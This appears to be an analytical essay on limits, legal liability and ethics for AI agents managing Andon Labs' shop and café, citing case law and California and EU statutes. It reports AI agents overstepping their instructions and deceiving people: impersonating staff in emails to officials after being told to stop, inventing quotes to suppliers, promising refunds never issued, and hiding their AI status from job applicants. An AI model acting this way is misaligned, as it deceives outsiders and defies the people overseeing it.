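### How Wikipedia's editors won limits on a bot

In 2010, developers introduced ClueBot, a program that automatically removes vandalism such as spam and profanity from Wikipedia. It caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it could also remove an honest contribution without asking the volunteer editor who made it.

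In a study published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, Ostern, Maruping and colleagues examined several weeks of public debate from the bot's approval process. According to CU Boulder's summary, *The rise of the bot boss*, contributors objected to the bot's authority over their work. The developers responded by refining its rules, limiting its authority and creating formal ways to challenge its decisions.

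Wikipedia editors couldn't change ClueBot themselves, but they could complain to a committee that decided what the bot was allowed to do, and the committee could go back to the developers. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, calls this a "bot-human-bot negotiation". According to CU Boulder, it led over time to lower error rates and better ways to review the bot's work. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) also describes people on Wikipedia negotiating rules for how bots operate.

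Through appeals, an editor could get an edit restored and the developers could learn where the bot's rules were wrong. A log could have listed the removed edits, but the person who wrote an edit is well placed to explain why it wasn't vandalism. Appeals miss harm that people don't know about or are afraid to report. They also take time for both the person who complains and whoever hears the complaint.

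The editors' solution kept a useful bot running. In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG, the version then in use, broke down four times, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these breakdowns as natural experiments and found that the time taken to reverse edits almost doubled, though other people and programs did eventually reverse the bad ones. Switching the bot off for good would therefore have slowed repairs and given volunteers more work, but not caused permanent damage.

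Shop workers are in a weaker position than Wikipedia's editors were. The editors argued in public, in large numbers, while the bot was still awaiting approval, and their income didn't depend on the outcome. An edit is also easy to restore, whereas a worker who wins an appeal months after being dismissed may have had to take another job. Andon Market has only a few workers, and the people who would hear an appeal against Luna's recommendation to dismiss one of them had prompted that recommendation.

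A small shop can still copy the main features. It can give staff the name of a person to take complaints to, preferably someone who took no part in the decision. It can put a disputed rule or warning on hold until that person answers, since few staff decisions are urgent. The person needs the power to change the agent's instructions as well as the decision, or the same complaint will come back.

### Which decisions a shop manager should take alone

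The table applies these limits to an agent that manages a small gift shop, using illustrative amounts. For each decision, it gives the strongest practical way to enforce the limit.

| Decision | Place | How to enforce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder usual stock, up to $200 an order and $1,000 a week | Takes alone | Card limits | Mistakes are small, and the shop can usually sell the goods |
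| Give a discount within the owner's cap | Takes alone | Till software rejects larger discounts | The customer is waiting, and the agent knows what the customer said |
| Give a gift that cost the shop up to $10 | Reports weekly | Till software records each gift | One gift is cheap, but a habit of giving may not be |
| Swap two shifts when both workers agree | Reports the same day | Scheduling software rejects unlawful hours | The workers consent, and the owner needs to know who is opening the shop |
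| Remind a worker about lateness | Reports each time | Software counts late arrivals | The worker gets early notice, and the owner sees any pattern |
| Give a larger gift, such as a $70 sweatshirt | Refers | Till software holds the gift for approval | An outsider gains from a yes, and the possible loss exceeds the cost of asking |
| Change a staff rule | Refers, with the staff's comments | The agent can draft changes but can't edit the handbook | The rule lasts, binds people who can't easily refuse, and can wait |
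| Hire, set pay, warn formally or dismiss | Refers | The agent has no access to contracts or payroll | The decision affects someone's income and is hard to undo |
| Sign a contract lasting more than a month | Refers | A human signs | The owner remains bound after circumstances change |
| Agree prices with a competitor | May not take | Instructions, training and checks on sent email | The owner's consent wouldn't make it lawful |
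| Pose as a human or invent a quote | May not take | Instructions, training and checks on sent email | It deceives people who never agreed to deal with the agent on those terms |
| Change its own permissions or logs | May not take | The agent's account has no access | It could remove the other limits |

Gifts appear twice because the risk depends on the amount. Asking about a cheap gift takes more of the owner's time than the gift is worth, so the owner is better off monitoring the total spent. The sweatshirt is a closer call under the ask-first rule, and an owner who values publicity could reasonably raise the limit. Making the gift conditional on the video would also give the owner time to reply.

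A change to the staff rules is an easier case, even though it costs no money. If a worker is on the phone while a customer waits, Luna can message that worker immediately, so the shop loses little by waiting a day or two for a new rule, and the staff can comment on the draft in the meantime. Because the handbook is read-only, the referral doesn't depend on Luna's judgment about what counts as a "policy shift".

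The table leaves the owner with only a few requests in a typical week, so the owner is more likely to read them. That could change if the agent started drafting a new rule after every quiet hour. The owner could then ask for all proposed rules together once a month and consider them as a plan.

Some of the strictest prohibitions have the weakest enforcement. Banks and tills can be set to block payments and discounts, but no simple setting separates an honest email to a supplier from a dishonest one. An agent allowed to write to outsiders can lie to them or propose an illegal deal, and a model reviewing its messages can miss what a human would catch. The owner can reduce the risk by holding the first message to any new business contact for approval, blocking known competitors' addresses and reading a random sample of the rest, but a supplier may still receive an invented quote before anyone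 checks it.

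## Who answers for what the agent does

A supplier who lowers a price because of a quote an agent invented can't recover the loss from the agent. Luna, for example, owns nothing, and nobody can sue it. The supplier has to claim against the business that deployed the agent, and so does a customer whose refund never arrives. Judges already have rules for human employees who exceed their authority and for contracts that machines make. Legislators are now adding rules for software that manages staff.

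### Actual and apparent authority

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of US common law that judges often follow, describes two main ways an agent can bind a principal. The agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take the action. It has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that it may act for the principal.

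Suppose an owner tells a human shop manager never to give more than 20% off, and the manager sells a $28 candle for $14. The manager has no actual authority to do this, but the customer knows only that the owner put this person in charge of the shop, and can normally hold the owner to the price. The owner can then claim the loss from the manager. An agent can therefore exceed its authority and still bind the principal, who in this case is the owner. The principal can also approve an unauthorised action afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

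Actual authority depends heavily on the instructions. Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, had slightly fuller instructions than those published for Luna. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), the company told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out operational details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. A human manager with those instructions could reasonably sign an electricity contract without asking first.

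They would not cover pretending to be a colleague in emails to licensing officials. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that someone told Mona to stop doing this, and Mona then did it again under another employee's name. The repeat was certainly overreach, because it broke an explicit instruction.

### Software as a tool of the business

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and the agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty. According to the commentary, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. As a result, the owner who would have claimed $14 from a human manager has nobody to claim it from, except perhaps the software's supplier.

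US law nevertheless lets software make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. Its dealings with a customer or another electronic agent can form a contract even if no human at the business knew the terms. The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute from 2000, bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

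In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days, but it also linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot.

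The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

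Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline carelessly gave false information and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, so the decision is narrower than the rule it is often cited for, that a company must keep its chatbot's promises. The decision binds no other court, in Canada or in California. Its reasoning is still hard to avoid, because any business that puts software in front of customers wants them to rely on the information it provides.

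### A discount the owner never approved

If Luna had a 20% cap on discounts and sold the same candle for $14, the owner would almost certainly have to accept the sale, even though nobody at the company knew about it. Andon Labs installed the phone so that customers could talk to the manager, and half price is an ordinary enough offer. The cap would still be useful for judging the agent's performance, but it wouldn't affect a customer who had never heard of it.

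A sign by the phone saying that discounts over 20% need a human's approval would change this for customers who read it, because they could no longer reasonably believe Luna had the authority. The sign would have to be hard to miss. In *Moffatt*, the airline was still liable even though a correct statement was one click away.

A buyer who knows that an offer is a mistake can't enforce it, and nobody could reasonably think that a shop meant to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. California law sometimes protects a seller even when the buyer didn't know about the mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper had printed the price of a used Jaguar as $25,995, which was $12,000 too low. The state's Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the sale because the mistake was serious, the dealer had acted in good faith and enforcing the price would have been grossly unfair.

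This would rarely help the owner of a shop agent. A customer who buys a tungsten cube can't tell that the price is below cost, and the loss on one cube is too small to make the sale grossly unfair. A court might also ask whether the owner had made a mistake at all or had accepted the risk of letting a language model set prices. An owner who knows an agent gives in to pressure is in a weaker position than a dealer whose newspaper misprinted a price.

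A free sweatshirt is different because a promise to give something away isn't normally enforceable. If Luna had promised a customer one for next week, the customer would probably have no claim. But once the customer has walked out with it, the gift is complete and the shop can't demand it back. If Luna had traded the sweatshirt for a firm promise to publish a video, both sides would have had a contract.

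An agent can also put a business at fault by failing to act. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that a vending agent in one of Andon Labs' simulations promised customers refunds and never issued them. In a real shop, a customer owed a refund could claim it from the owner, who might have no record of the request.

### Whose handbook is it?

An employer can change the instructions in a staff handbook much more freely than the promises. California law presumes that either side can end a job at any time, so an employer can usually introduce a new rule about phones and require staff to follow it from then on. The state's Labor Code requires employees to comply substantially with their employer's directions unless a direction is unlawful, is impossible to follow, or imposes a new and unreasonable burden.

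Promises can bind the employer. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the California Supreme Court accepted that personnel policies can help create an implied contract that limits the employer's power to dismiss. Their effect depends on their wording and the rest of the employment relationship, and a clear statement that the job is at will counts strongly against such a contract.

*Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) dealt with how an employer can withdraw such a promise. In 1986 the telephone company had told its managers that it would find them other management jobs if their own disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It announced in 1991 that it would end the policy the following April. Sixty former managers sued, arguing that no material change to the business plan had occurred.

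The court ruled for the company, four to three. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration that it adopted on its own if the policy has been in force for a reasonable time, the employer gives reasonable notice and the change doesn't take away benefits employees have already earned. The managers had accepted the new terms by staying at work after the notice. The dissenters thought the ruling made the original promise nearly worthless, since the company could drop it without meeting its own condition.

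*Asmus* would let Andon Market end a staff discount with reasonable notice. But Luna couldn't lawfully delete paid holiday that a worker had built up, because California treats it as wages. The phone rule is easier to defend because it takes away no promised benefit. It could still be unlawful if it applied during rest breaks, when California employers must give up control over how workers spend their time.

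Luna's attendance policy set out a warning before dismissal, but Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that lateness "could" lead to a warning and later to reduced hours or dismissal. If that is close to the original text, the policy left the shop free to choose its response and probably didn't oblige it to warn anyone first.

This holds whether or not a human at Andon Labs had read the rule. The head of a large company rarely reads every rule its managers write, but those rules are still the company's. Mint reports that Luna wrote the handbook after somebody asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. So the company had asked its software for a handbook and given it to staff as the shop's own. A worker reading it cannot tell which lines a person has approved.

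An employer could reasonably disown a rule it had never seen if it repealed the rule and restored whatever a worker had lost because of it. It couldn't reasonably discipline someone under the rule and also disown it. Petersson and Backlund saw the phone rule and apparently let it stand, which a court would probably treat as approval.

By the same reasoning, if a handbook rule is the employer's, so is what Luna tells staff when it ignores that rule. Mint quotes a message in which Luna told the worker whose dismissal it later recommended that being late was "no problem at all" and that the shop would open when the worker arrived. The message probably didn't make the dismissal unlawful, since an at-will employer needs no reason. But it would matter if the company opposed a claim for unemployment benefits by alleging misconduct, because the company would have to explain why its manager had kept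 excusing the conduct.

### What the camera adds

The camera that prompted the phone rule also supplied evidence for the dismissed worker's record. Mint quotes an internal note in which Luna wrote that the front-door camera showed the shop empty with the door open at 16:10. This is better evidence than the image behind the phone rule, since an empty shop needs little interpretation.

California allows employers to film a shop floor, where customers can see the staff anyway. It forbids filming in toilets and changing rooms, and recording a confidential conversation requires everyone's consent. The OECD's AI-generated incident entry classifies Luna's surveillance of workers as a direct harm to their rights, but it doesn't identify a law that the surveillance broke.

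National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that California's AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a worker's emotional state, with a safety exception whose scope is unclear. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Noting that a worker is holding a phone doesn't infer emotion, but a language model describing an image can easily add, unasked, that the person looks bored or annoyed. An owner who uses such a model on camera images should therefore forbid comments on mood and check the logs for them. The EU AI Act already bans inferring emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses.

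### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the main California law on dismissals by software, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he complained it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. SB 947 covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees, and leaves out the hiring, promotion and independent contractors that the earlier bill would have covered.

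The statute in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) applies from 1 July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision, using either the data behind that output or other material such as personnel files, evaluations or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

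National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, which wrongly gives January as the start date, uses the example of a program that flags an employee as chronically absent when the personnel file shows the employee was on protected leave. The employer can't use that finding to dismiss the employee.

The employer must also give the worker a separate written notice with the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, name a human contact, and mention the ban on retaliation. The worker can ask for a meaningful description of the personal data the system used. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that workers have no direct right to sue under the act, though they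 may try to use a general state law that lets employees bring claims for Labor Code violations.

Luna is probably an automated decision system. The statute's definition covers computation that produces "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment. Luna writes whole paragraphs, but its phrase "parting ways" is a recommendation. The statute has no exemption for small employers, so it covers a shop with three workers.

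However, the law excludes much of what Luna does. Luna could still choose whom to interview, set pay and rewrite the phone rule without triggering the duty of human review, although other laws on discrimination and wages would apply. A formal warning is more likely to count as discipline. If it does, an owner who let an agent issue one automatically after the third late arrival would be relying solely on the system. A friendly reminder probably falls outside the law, and so might a tool that simply counts late arrivals, because the law's definition excludes calculators and databases.

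### Testing the dismissal

Andon Market's worker lost the job in July 2026, before the law existed. If the same thing happened after 1 July 2027, Andon Labs could credibly deny relying solely on Luna, since its staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

It is less clear whether the company relied on Luna *primarily*, a word the statute doesn't define. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays a report in TIME, says that Luna recommended dismissal only after a manager had asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit". Petersson admitted that the question was "leading". That suggests a human had largely made the decision, in which case the duties to corroborate and notify wouldn't apply. But the company announced that an AI boss had fired a human. Once somebody shows that an employer used such a system for the decision, the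 employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

This creates an odd incentive to push the software towards dismissal. The more a manager does so, the easier it is for the employer to say that the software wasn't the main basis for the decision, and the less the worker has to be told. The law protects workers from decisions that no person made, but it does little about a manager who has already decided to dismiss someone and wants a recommendation that agrees.

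Andon Labs could probably have used clock-in records to check the central claim, that the worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The earlier warnings would have been harder to confirm. In the log that Mint quotes, Luna found "no prior formal step on file", so a careful reviewer would look for a record of the conversations that Andon Labs said had taken place. The statute doesn't require the reviewer to be independent or to hear from the worker, so the person who asked the leading question could also have done the review.

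The most likely violation is a failure to give written notice, since none of the reports mentions a document accompanying the conversation. If the company had relied primarily on Luna, a conversation alone would have broken the law. The $500 penalty is about two days' rent for the shop, so it would hardly deter the company.

The EU AI Act is broader. It classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor workers' performance. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that EU legislators postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act wouldn't apply to a shop in San Francisco whose agent affects nobody in Europe, but it would apply to the café in Stockholm, where the same dismissal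 could easily have happened.

| | California's SB 947 | EU AI Act | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Someone corroborates a decision based primarily on the system | Someone with training, competence and authority oversees the system throughout its use | Staff prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal |
| Information for workers | Written notice with the decision; description of their data on request | Notice before the employer starts using the system; explanation of a decision on request | Workers learned at different times that Luna was an AI; no report mentions a written notice |
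| Records | No general duty to keep logs | Employer keeps the system's logs for at least six months | Conversation logs exist, but Luna recorded only six of 17 late arrivals |
| Hiring | Not covered | Covered | Luna ran the interviews and often didn't say it was an AI |
| Maximum penalty | $500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for small firms, whichever is lower) | None, because neither law applied |

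Under the EU rules, the months before the dismissal would be a bigger problem than the dismissal itself. The overseer has to monitor the system while it operates, and nobody appears to have noticed that Luna had stopped applying its attendance policy until the lateness had become chronic. Luna's silence in interviews would also be a breach, because employers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

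Europe's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. By analogy, an employer that nearly always follows its agent's advice might not escape the rule by having a person sign off on each decision.

### Do rules for tools fit agents?

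Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act suits conventional systems better than agents. The Act assumes that regulators can define a system's boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides neatly between the model's developer, the system's provider and the business that uses it. But an agent may take on new tasks after deployment, and the people who could correct a problem may lack the information to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act's measures of performance, which are accuracy, consistency and robustness, are poor ways to judge whether an agent can do a job.

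Luna illustrates the difficulty with "intended purpose", on which the high-risk category depends. A general-purpose agent isn't high-risk just because it could manage people. A shopkeeper who tells it to hire staff gives it a high-risk purpose and may take on the heavier duties of a provider. If the shopkeeper says only "make a profit" and the agent advertises a job unprompted, it is unclear whether anyone intended that purpose. A sensible court would say that a shopkeeper who lets the agent keep hiring has adopted the purpose, but the shopkeeper might not learn of the duties until after breaking them.

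Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a more optimistic view of existing law in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They point out that the law often judges conduct against an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and they would hold the people and companies that design and deploy AI responsible on that basis. This approach could fill the gap that seems to arise because many legal rules depend on intent and software has none.

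If a human buyer had used the invented quote to get a better price from a supplier, the employer would usually be liable for the buyer's fraud. But fraud requires someone who knew the statement was false, and there may be no such person when software invents the quote and the owner never sees it. The supplier can still argue, much as Moffatt did, that the owner was careless in letting the agent negotiate unsupervised. Andon Labs would find it especially hard to call the lie unforeseeable, since it has published several reports of models telling such lies.

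*Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 case in Singapore, shows the risk of comparing AI agents to tools. Two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed the trades. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That works for a program that always does what its code specifies. But nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs chose the words of Luna's emails in advance, so judges using the same method would find no relevant knowledge. A dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, asked instead what a reasonable person would have thought on learning of the trades, and this approach would work equally well for a language model.

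On the whole, rules based on who deployed the software work much better for agents than rules based on what the software was for. A customer with a receipt doesn't need to know whether Luna planned the discount, but a regulator who has to classify Luna before it opens a shop needs to predict what it will do there.

### Proposals on liability

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

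Some scholars would go further and treat the business like an employer, which is liable for what employees do in the course of their work even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposed that a company should be liable for algorithms that it controls and benefits from. Suppliers would then no longer have to prove carelessness, but the rule may be harsh on a small shopkeeper who can't inspect or retrain the model. The fairest version would let the shopkeeper recover part of the loss from the developer if the fault lay in the model, although developers' contracts often exclude such claims.

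Another proposal is to give the agent its own legal status. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they cause, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year. The danger is that an owner could put $1,000 in the agent's account and owe nothing more when it causes a $50,000 loss. Compulsory insurance would reduce that danger, but the insurer would then cover most of the loss, and an owner can buy insurance without giving software legal status.

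Companies already offer some of the same protection. News Anyway describes Andon Market as a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs fully owns. If the subsidiary signs a supply contract and runs out of money, the supplier can't normally claim from the parent. The Next Web says liability is a harder question when nobody is answerable for the agent. An owner can get fairly close to that situation by putting the agent in an ordinary company that holds little cash.

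Liability should also make owners more careful. Suppose an agent's order has a 20% chance of being wrong, and each wrong order costs the supplier $40 in staff time. The expected loss is $8 per order, and a check by the owner costs $3, so the check is worthwhile overall. An owner who doesn't bear the $8 loss has no reason to spend the $3. Liability would give the owner that reason, but only if suppliers made claims, and hardly any would go to court over $40.

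### People who never agreed to take part

The main ethical objection to these trials concerns losses too small to sue over. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the trials take time from people who haven't opted in. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. When Mona made mistakes with orders, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel them. Willison thinks such experiments should keep a human in the loop for any outbound action that affects other people.

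Luna's job applicants and the shop's muralist have a similar complaint, because many of them gave Luna their time before they knew it was an AI.

Andon Labs responds with its general defence that somebody should find the problems before AI managers become common. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told AFP that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people (Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). According to PYMNTS, the company describes the café as a controlled environment for exposing failures.

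This is a good reply to concerns about the workers, who know about the experiment and have contracts with a human company, though even their consent has limits. Felix Carson, an employee at Andon Market, told TIME that being managed by an AI was "nauseating" but that he needed the work, according to Mint. The reply is much weaker for the police officer who had to read the sketch, because the officer had no control over the environment, while the company can step in at any time.

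The company could also point out that inexperienced human café owners send bad applications and panicked emails too, and nobody asks suppliers for research consent. Suppliers at least get paid for the orders they fill. But mistakes take up a human owner's time and embarrass them, which limits how many they make, whereas an agent can write a tenth emergency email as easily as the first. Human owners also don't make mistakes partly in order to learn from them. University researchers who studied people this way would usually need approval from an ethics board, but the US federal rules that require it mainly cover research with federal funding or oversight.

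Willison's remedy would be burdensome if the company applied it literally, because nearly everything Luna does is an outbound message, and a person who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them. Andon Labs could meet most of the objection with less effort. It could have the agent identify itself as an AI in the first line of every job advertisement and first email, so people can decline to deal with it. A human could check applications to public authorities, which can't decline, and any repeated change to an order. The company could also offer to pay suppliers for time the agent wastes, without waiting for one of them to sue.
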